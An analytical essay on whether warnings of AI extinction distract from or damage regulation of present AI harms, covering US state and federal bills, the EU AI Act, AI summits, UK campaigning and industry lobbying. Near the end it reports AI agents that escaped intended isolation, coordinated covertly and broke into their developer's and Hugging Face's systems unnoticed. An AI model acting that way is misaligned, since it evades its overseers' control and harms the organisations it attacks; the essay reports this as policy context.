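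A legislator could support all this without believing that AI might cause extinction. But the Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement, and its lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. Opponents used the connection. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk. The framing probably did some harm here, because it let opponents argue about science fiction instead of audits.

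Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he worried that it would burden California's companies, and he objected that it covered the largest models but ignored smaller, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous. The second reason resembles the critics' view that rules should depend on the harm a system does. In his veto message, Newsom still agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

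In the same weeks, Newsom signed laws on election deepfakes, sexual deepfakes, and digital copies of performers. A federal judge later struck down two of the election laws. Months of argument over SB 1047 evidently did not stop the legislature from addressing present harms, though nobody knows what else legislators might have written in that time. The backlash against SB 1047 did not spread to the deepfake and digital-copy bills.

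The results in 2025 were closer to the reverse. Newsom signed SB 53, written by the same senator as SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who report risks. The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, including one in which a model evades its developer's control. Newsom also signed a law on companion chatbots, but vetoed a bill that would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers.

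California has done more about catastrophic risk than nearly any other state, and it has also kept passing laws on ordinary harms. A critic who looked only at SB 53 and the veto of the labour bill could say that the state had put extinction risk ahead of labour. Newsom said the labour bill was too broad, much as he had said that SB 1047 was badly targeted, and business groups had opposed both bills. In 2026 California enacted laws on AI auditors and on firing by AI alone, two subjects on which earlier bills had been vetoed.

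SB 53 succeeded where SB 1047 failed mainly because it requires less of companies. It relies on disclosure and drops the broad liability they feared most. Its supporters could also cite a report recommending transparency, written by experts Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047. Both bills addressed much the same catastrophic scenarios, so it is hard to credit or blame existential-risk framing for the different outcomes.

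New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which also requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It takes effect in January 2027. A separate New York law on companion chatbots, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Illinois's SB 315 is another state measure on frontier AI.

In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. The example in his order was again a law on present harms, Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. But the order could also apply to California's and New York's laws on catastrophic risk, so a backlash against rules on present harms could still damage rules on catastrophic risk.

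### Bills in Congress

In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked several organisations, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the bill's definition of superintelligence includes any AI able to destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The House and Senate versions both went to committee.

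More conventional bills followed. By early December there were three serious ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

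None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California could still regulate hiring software. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, that liability doesn't depend on a catastrophe, so a small business damaged by a malfunctioning agent might benefit too.

The next Congress will be a better test of crowding out, because Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised more than they have time to do. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists investigations into AI companies, chip exports, data centres, surveillance and elections. A new caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen House members from both parties. If the caucus members get hearings on AI safety and the surveillance hearings never take place, the critics will have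 a good example of crowding out.

### Europe's two timetables

The European Union seems to offer the best evidence for crowding out. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains two large sets of duties. One covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The other covers high-risk uses, including hiring, credit, education and policing, which account for most of the critics' examples. The duties for models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Most of the high-risk duties were also due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

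The rules for models do cover catastrophe. Developers of the most powerful models must assess "systemic" risks, and the code of practice that helps them comply lists four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All developers of general-purpose models must also meet copyright duties and publish a summary of their training data. Hanna and Bender had complained that OpenAI kept its training data secret.

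People on both sides of the dispute wanted the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied for this for years. In April 2023, researchers including Timnit Gebru demanded it too, arguing that companies would otherwise escape responsibility for discrimination and other harms by passing it to their customers. The high-risk list dated from the Commission's first draft in 2021 and remained through the year of extinction warnings. As enacted, the Act added duties for general-purpose AI to the high-risk rules without replacing them.

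The postponement came later and had other causes. European standards bodies missed their deadlines for the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply with the high-risk duties, and businesses asked for a delay. In September 2025, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on European competitiveness shaped the Commission's agenda, called for a pause on the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were clearer. The Commission presented the postponement as simplification, and hardly any of those who supported it argued that Europe should address extinction risk first.

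Attention to frontier models may still have indirectly crowded out other work. The Commission also missed its own deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and its AI Office had spent much of its first year on the code for general-purpose models. If officials who could have written that guidance were working on the code, the focus on frontier models took staff time away from the guidance. Staffing records might show whether this happened. But the standards would have been late anyway, because separate organisations write them.

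The high-risk duties were also bound to draw a larger coalition of opponents than the strictest rules for models. The duties apply to banks, hospitals, manufacturers and employers across Europe, while the model rules apply to a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese. The law that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, so the legislators who voted for the delay were still willing to act on a present harm that alarmed them.

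### From Bletchley to New Delhi

International summits changed more than laws did. The UK held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and focused it on frontier AI. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias or misinformation, but thought existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle them.

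| Summit | Main agenda | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Frontier AI: misuse and loss of control | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Safety commitments from 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation, trust and governance | Declaration that the US and UK refused to sign |
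| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development, access and the benefits of AI | Declaration on spreading AI's benefits |

Bletchley was a small meeting, mostly of ministers, company heads and researchers. In an open letter, more than 100 trade unions, charities and experts called the summit a missed opportunity and complained that the people most affected by AI were shut out. This is the best evidence in the record for *Nature*'s claim that the framing narrows the conversation, because someone organising a meeting about rogue AI has much more reason to invite the companies that might build it than a union of warehouse workers.

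The focus later broadened, however. Bletchley also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio, which covers bias, privacy, jobs and the environment as well as loss of control. Paris drew participants from more than 100 countries and gave charities and unions a larger role, and New Delhi had a public exhibition. By then the complaints came from people more worried about the dangers of powerful AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called Paris a missed opportunity, the same words Bletchley's critics had used, because it had given those dangers too little attention.

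France wanted investment and India wanted AI for development, so either host would probably have moved the summit agenda away from safety even without a backlash against extinction talk. JD Vance, the American vice president, did sound like part of such a backlash when he told the Paris summit that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities and not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. But a backlash doesn't explain why Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. The UK government said that the declaration did too little on national security and lacked practical clarity on global governance.

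Three days after the Paris summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government had created the institute around the time of the Bletchley summit to test frontier models. It announced that the renamed institute would address chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team studying fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

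The new name disappointed people in both camps, but the change in remit was uneven. The government dropped bias, added fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms, and kept research on loss of control. It said the change sharpened the focus on security. It may also have wanted to please the Trump administration, which disliked anything that resembled policing speech, though ministers did not say so. Bias was excluded by a definition of safety built around crime and national security, which is close to what Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn against.

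The British institute has kept its funding. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American counterpart's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

### ControlAI and the British parliament

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has tested whether legislators will listen to direct talk of extinction. Its staff began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024. They describe the danger "without mincing words", as the group's founder writes (Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*), and then ask the parliamentarians for public support.

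*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a colleague, is the most detailed account. Both writers belong to a community that ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on a draft. By 5 May 2026, about three full-time advisers had held more than 160 meetings and won 125 supporters from several parties, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. Roughly half of the politicians they met who were not already supporters signed afterwards.

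These politicians signed before the AI hacking incidents of July 2026, so those can't explain their support. The result contrasts with Social Change Lab's trial, in which extinction was the theme least likely to make British adults act. A conversation gives a speaker time to answer objections. A member of parliament can also do something about the danger, and research on fear appeals suggests that frightening messages are more persuasive to people who can. But politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open-minded than those who don't, so the conversion rate is probably higher than ControlAI could achieve with the rest.

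The legislators signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. The statement itself claims only that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and it asks the UK to deliver "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which the government had already promised. A politician could sign it while doubting that AI will ever threaten humanity's survival. The campaign shows that talking about extinction does not put legislators off, but it is weaker evidence that they have come to believe in the risk.

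ControlAI's admirers compare it with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, the closest in method to a fast recruitment drive, took about five and a half years to get 246 parliamentarians behind its climate and nature bill. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask got 412 MPs to sign a motion for a climate law and helped to produce the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI looks fast by comparison, but the Big Ask had also mobilised some 200,000 people to write to their MPs. The People's Pledge, another of the eight, campaigned for a referendum on EU membership and contributed to constitutional change, which lgonza calls a much bigger success than ControlAI's so far.

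ControlAI's work led to two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with the group's help. It would have let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, defined as a likely large-scale failure of infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. ControlAI calls these "last resort" powers. The government rejected the idea of such a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

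Sobel went further on 8 September with a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, treats the bill and the American proposals as parts of one push. Miotti, ControlAI's founder, defends the bill bluntly in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. The bill's own language is more restrained. It defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage the country's security by neutralising or circumventing the human authorities, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Warnings of extinction drew politicians' attention, but the drafters framed the bill in terms of national security. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, describes the same emphasis on national security in the work of Luciana Berger,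 a member of the Lords who leads the cause for ControlAI.

Neither the amendment nor the bill had government support. Private members' bills rarely become law without it, and Mondaq's lawyers did not expect Sobel's to get much further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November. More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). So far the campaign has not produced a binding rule.

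The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, justified doing nothing by arguing that the country had in effect banned superintelligence already, because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. The lawyer John Buyers said this overstated the position (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Training on unlicensed work may lead to a lawsuit from the owners, but that is not a ban. Narayan was using a law that protects artists and writers from one of AI's present harms as an excuse not to pass one on catastrophic risk. Critics fear the reverse, that attention to catastrophic risk will crowd out action on present harms.

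British law as a whole also addresses present harms more than future catastrophe. Britain hosted the summit most focused on extinction but has no statute on frontier AI, while in 2025 it made creating sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent a crime. The two concerns need not conflict, though Breese describes legislators as torn between them. Parliament's human rights committee has called for an AI bill to address threats to human rights, and Sobel, the sponsor of the superintelligence ban, spoke in support of the committee's report. Labour had promised a comprehensive AI law that could have dealt with both concerns, but ministers never introduced it.

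Burnham has since adopted some of the campaigners' language. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also disclosed to the committee that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and that the government had taken some of its services offline. According to WSOC-TV, he wants the G20 countries to sign a compact on AI in November 2027, based on human control, transparency, independent oversight and keeping AI from people who would misuse it.

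## Whether extinction warnings serve AI companies and fuel the race

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Sacks was replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

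Critics on the left share the suspicion but want a different policy. *The Nation* quotes Sacks alongside the radical writer Richard Seymour, who argued in *Jacobin* that treating machines as agents hides the human purposes behind them. *The Nation* regards the inflated threat as corporate hype, though it grants that the researchers' fears are more than fearmongering. It wants AI companies nationalised. Sacks thinks safety is up to the developers (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), which would leave it to the companies whose motives he distrusts. So even proof that the companies exaggerate would not settle whether to regulate them.

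Critics say extinction warnings may advertise how powerful a product is, attract investors, help established companies get rules that hurt their competitors, or push governments into a race.

### Advertising and investment

Griffin, in *That terrifying future threat posed by AI?*, calls panic about the scale of AI "a marketing tactic". The British magazine Prospect similarly argues that people who promote AI and people who predict doom both end up proclaiming its awesome power. Critics have not produced the evidence needed to show that such warnings sell products, which would be either company records recommending the tactic or an experiment in which business customers offered to pay more after reading a warning.

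The idea that warnings serve AI companies is most plausible for warnings about hacking. According to a Los Angeles Times column, *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026), AI companies boast that their models easily find unknown flaws in software, then sell services to find and patch those flaws. A bank that hears a model could break into its systems has a reason to buy access before criminals do, but hearing that a model might kill everyone gives it no such reason.

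The warnings seem to be poor advertising to the general public. The investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was turning people against AI, which fed opposition to data centres and made business harder. Amodei replied that the cause was a crisis of trust, and that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). Both men have money at stake, and neither offered data on what had changed people's minds. But because Baker invests in the industry, his complaint is some evidence against the theory that warnings are good for business.

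Griffin's own example, Mrinank Sharma, also fits the theory badly. Sharma was a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, warned that the world was in peril, and hoped to study poetry.

A correlation supports the claim about investment. Anthropic, whose chief executive is known for his warnings, was valued at about $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, up from $965 billion in May. But Kahn cites a report that by August Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025, partly because of demand for its coding tools. Investors could want a share of that revenue whatever they thought about extinction. Nvidia, which does not use extinction warnings to promote its chips, has grown about fivefold in value since late 2023.

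Anthropic's listing makes a better test possible. Researchers could check whether its shares tend to rise relative to those of other AI companies on days when its executives issue warnings. They would have to leave out days with other news, such as 30 November, when Amodei published five principles for AI legislation but also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks (Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026)).

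The listing also enlarged the conflict of interest. By one estimate, nearly 600 employees made more than $100 million each. An employee with that much stock gains if a warning impresses investors but loses if it persuades a government to stop the company's work.

### Which rules the companies backed

Accusations of regulatory capture are hard to test, because a critic can attribute any position a company takes to self-interest. The critic can say the company supports a rule to burden its competitors or opposes it to escape control. It is more useful to ask whom a rule would burden, and whether the company accepts rules that would burden its own business.

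The accusation goes back to the first warnings. The Conversation pointed out in 2023 that Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested government licences for companies trusted to train AI. Emad Mostaque, then head of rival Stability AI, called licences something like "kinda a moat", meaning a barrier that protects an established business. Altman signed the extinction statement that same month. The table shows what OpenAI did afterwards.

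| Date | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Opposed California's SB 1047, preferring federal rules |
| March 2025 | Proposed regulatory relief in return for working with the government |
| 2025 | Lobbied against California's SB 53 |
| June 2026 | Proposed mandatory federal tests, without a power to block a model's release |
| August 2026 | Asked California to strengthen SB 53 |
| September 2026 | Called for mandatory national rules |

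The company resisted California's main proposals for binding rules on catastrophic risk for two years. That is evidence against the simplest version of the capture theory, in which companies warn of extinction in order to be regulated. It is consistent with a different suspicion, that they wanted credit for the warning without the regulation.

OpenAI (2024) argued in its letter on SB 1047 that the federal government should handle dangers such as biological weapons, and that state rules could cause America to lose its lead in AI. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the company had not criticised any provision of the bill (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024)). ThePrint reported that Meta and Google, whose AI chief Demis Hassabis had also signed the extinction statement, wrote to Wiener with concerns too.

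In its letter, OpenAI suggested that states could legislate on bias in hiring and on deepfakes instead of catastrophic risk. The distraction hypothesis would not predict this, because a company whose head had warned of extinction was steering legislators towards present harms.

Anthropic behaved more as the critics would expect, helping to weaken the bill before giving it qualified support. In his letter to the governor, Amodei urged California to keep "a laser focus on catastrophic risks" and not to use the bill for unrelated goals. Anthropic (2024) had first asked for amendments, and legislators removed a proposed regulator and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. The company concluded only after these changes, and with reservations, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

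The bill would have required safety plans much like the one Anthropic already had. Requiring what one company already does voluntarily costs that company little and costs more for competitors that don't do it. But the bill exempted cheaper models, so the competitors facing higher costs would have been other large developers.

Amodei similarly defends Anthropic's later proposals, which he says try to slow the leading companies while giving smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or spending on training. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. When OpenAI asked California to add monitoring of models during development, Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, said the cost could create a moat against smaller companies. OpenAI had made nearly the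 same argument a year earlier, writing that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This would happen only if California later extended the rules to smaller companies. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, even if they helped OpenAI.

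Exemptions for start-ups don't resolve every complaint, because a leading company may be worried about a large competitor that gives its models away. A developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could not comply with a duty to keep them secret, for instance. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models, and OpenAI says safety policy should not become a disguised policy against them, but the wording of a bill will be better evidence of how it treats open models than either assurance.

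### OpenAI's call for national rules

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, security standards and incident reports. The rules would apply to the "handful" of laboratories building the most capable systems (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, also endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had not supported some of them before. NDTV reported that the company had lobbied against some of them (*In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*).

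Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities, but other explanations fit the dates equally well. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, Congress was discussing new rules anyway, and the company was preparing to go public. OpenAI also gave up little by endorsing the state bills, since all four had already passed the legislature and the governor signed two of them that same day (The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). The company would be much more convincing if it supported a particular federal bill that would delay its own models.

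A company can also capture a mandatory rule by helping to write it. OpenAI's June plan called for compulsory evaluations but no regulator with the power to decide whether a model could be released (CSO Online, *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the plan never defined "severe risk", on which its main duties depended, and left the government to develop tests later with the companies it would be testing. Rules like that could require very little of OpenAI, and they could count as capture even if they harmed no start-up.

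Amodei's November principles go further than OpenAI's June plan because they would let the government block both the release of a dangerous model and its training. Hot Air, a conservative site hostile to Anthropic, suspects that the outside testers would come from groups with financial and personal ties to the company. The concern is still reasonable, and officials could address it by requiring testers to disclose who funds them and refusing to license any that depend on the companies they inspect.

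Sacks objects to requiring any approval before release, which he calls a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle licensing offices known for their queues. Kahn answers that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to follow more federal and local rules than an AI company does, and the city still has over 3,000 restaurants. Restaurants are a weak comparison, because opening one doesn't require a billion-dollar data centre. But that difference also weakens Sacks's argument, because computing power already costs too much for most companies to reach the frontier, and a safety team costs little by comparison.

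Concern about extinction could also have served the industry more directly, through a political deal. In autumn 2025 the policy writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht advised AI safety advocates to accept the blocking of many state AI laws in exchange for a federal law on frontier AI, even if this meant abandoning their allies on other issues. This would have given the industry something it wanted and might have sacrificed state protections against present harms. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *A deal not worth making* that the deal would confirm critics' picture of safety advocates as "conniving and in bed with industry". The leading federal bills of December 2026 leave stronger state laws in place, so they don't include this trade.

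### Lobbying and campaign money

The AI companies best known for extinction warnings have become serious lobbyists, but they still spend less than Google, an older company with many other interests. Anthropic first registered to lobby the federal government in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter, when Meta spent $5.1 million (Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023)). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, both company records (Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026)). Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

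These totals don't show what the companies asked for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a topic in a filing doesn't show which side the company took or whether it got what it wanted. Anthropic listed child safety, chip exports and the electricity costs of data centres, while OpenAI listed copyright, security tests and oversight of frontier models. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said the industry's lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support (PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026)).

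Campaign spending is easier to interpret because the money went to two super PAC networks with opposing aims. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give directly to candidates. The figures for the November midterms come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Anthropic and AI safety advocates | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman |
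| Aim | Stricter rules | Light federal rules |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic has provided half of the $80 million that Public First's parent group had raised by the summer or autumn. Anthropic's contribution is about seven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have spent much less. But we would also expect this spending from a company that hopes to gain from regulation, so it shows that Anthropic is committed but doesn't show why.

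The $25 million that Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future complicates OpenAI's September appeal, although OpenAI emphasizes that it is independent of the group. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the group's campaign against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier AI. Bores lost his primary even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him, more than the roughly $8 million Leading the Future spent opposing him.

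Leading the Future's better record proves little, because the group backed many candidates in safe seats. The money also did little to spread either side's view of AI. Leading the Future planned to campaign on subjects such as immigration and the economy, sometimes without mentioning AI (Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026)). One advertisement supporting a Utah Republican on Public First's list simply quoted Trump's praise for her (Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026)).

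Some politicians have used the warnings to attack the industry, although *Nature*'s editors had expected talk of all-powerful AI to weaken the case for regulation. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, for example, said that tech titans were building bunkers while warning that their own AI could cause human extinction.

### Speakers with and without a stake

Many people who warn of extinction don't sell AI, including Bengio, an academic, and Hinton, who gave up his job at Google. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic about ten weeks before it listed on the stock market. Giving up a well-paid job is evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still be wrong, and can help a former employer by describing its technology as immensely powerful.

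People with a stake in a warning can still be right. Smoke alarm makers profit from the fear of fire, but houses do burn down, and anyone can check the danger against fire records. Some similar records exist for AI. OpenAI might want people to think its models are powerful, but its agents did break into another company's systems, which supports warnings about hacking and loss of control over current models.

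Like Nick Clegg at Meta, others who play down the danger have an interest in the outcome of the debate. Sacks and Baker are investors, and Andreessen and Horowitz hold large stakes in AI companies that strict rules might slow down. Sacks also concedes more than his slogans suggest. On a podcast in May 2025, he called loss of control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World Woke Up* (2026)).

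### Racing and negotiating

*Nature*'s editors also feared that doomsday talk would push nations to race. Whether it does may depend on which part of the message governments believe. Governments have a reason to build AI first if they believe it will give its owner overwhelming power, but less reason if they believe nobody can control it, because the winner would lose control too. Even then, a government that expects its rival to build the system anyway may still race, hoping to build it more carefully. Warnings are therefore more likely to produce restraint when governments can also make an agreement and check that others are keeping it.

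American officials have mostly used the argument about AI's power. Trump made American leadership the goal of AI policy in January 2025, and in 2026 he signed an order renaming AI "superintelligence". Sacks says China will win if American models have to wait for approval, and he considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". He also told CBS News that fear of AI was becoming a panic. He accepts much of what the companies say about AI's power but rejects their more extreme warnings, so his wish to go faster is hard to blame on those warnings.

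The companies have encouraged the race more directly. OpenAI (2025) told the White House it was pleased that the government recognised how much America's lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy. That argument doesn't depend on extinction risk. Anthropic has argued from both danger and rivalry. Amodei compared exporting advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Wilcox, 2026, in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*). Export controls could reduce the danger by slowing one competitor, but they could also persuade China that it has to catch up. Whatever Amodei's reasons, they would also help Anthropic compete with Chinese companies.

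Fear of a dangerous model seems to have already made Britain want more AI of its own. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, which PYMNTS attributes to cybersecurity concerns. Kahn cites a report that the restriction helped prompt a British review of the effects of losing access to American models. Britain says it is reducing its dependence through a £1.1 billion hardware plan and a £500 million fund for domestic AI. The fear was of hacking rather than extinction, and Britain may have wanted its own industry anyway, but the sequence is close to the one *Nature*'s editors described.

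The same kind of fear has also brought governments together, most clearly at the Bletchley summit, where the United States and China signed the same declaration. The danger was the subject of the meeting, so the link between warnings and talks is fairly clear, but it is much less clear that the talks slowed anyone down. Deepak P. notes that a declaration by 29 countries, which met in New Delhi a month later through another partnership, gave more weight to innovation.

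In its 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, a proposed binding law, OpenAI cited the declarations from international talks at Bletchley and Seoul as evidence that Washington was already dealing with the problem. By September 2026, the company was asking for compatible international standards that would cover when AI development should slow or stop.

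## Two kinds of warning compared in summer and autumn 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into outside systems. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI could kill everyone. The companies' disclosures described events that had already happened, while Coxon's warning was a prediction about systems nobody has built yet. Comparing the reactions gives a rough idea of what existential-risk framing adds, though the two warnings were closely connected.

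### From the July break-in to Coxon's resignation

Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and work together. They attacked both OpenAI's own infrastructure and Hugging Face, and OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

People inside the industry reacted first. That month, over 1,100 people working at the leading AI companies signed an open letter calling on the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts the letter among at least five notable resignations and mass statements over safety since 2023.

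Coxon was much less senior than many of the letter's signatories. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

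NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End* quotes posts in which Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

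Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, where he said current models could at worst hack into something and damage infrastructure. He also called events like the Hugging Face attack "warning shots" in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. His prediction was about future systems, but he used the July break-in as evidence for it.

### What reached the public

Coxon's post spread much further than similar posts by people who had resigned before him.

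| Resignation post on X | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 150 million in two days |

The first two figures come from Lichtenberg and the third from Forlini (2026), another *Fortune* journalist. A view only means that the post appeared on someone's screen, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

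The press responded just as quickly. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive on the resignation the same evening, according to The Daily Wire. The next day, PBS News Hour spent seven minutes on the subject in *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), and Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Coxon also had a Wikipedia article by then, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*.

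Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic among millions of people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed a statement about that risk more than three years earlier, in May 2023.

No comparable count exists for the July break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor's impression was that it got orders of magnitude less attention than Coxon did. This fits what Engagious found in August, when most people in its focus groups had not heard of the hack. Narayanan and Kapoor think it got less attention because hacks are in the news every day and this one did no known harm to ordinary people.

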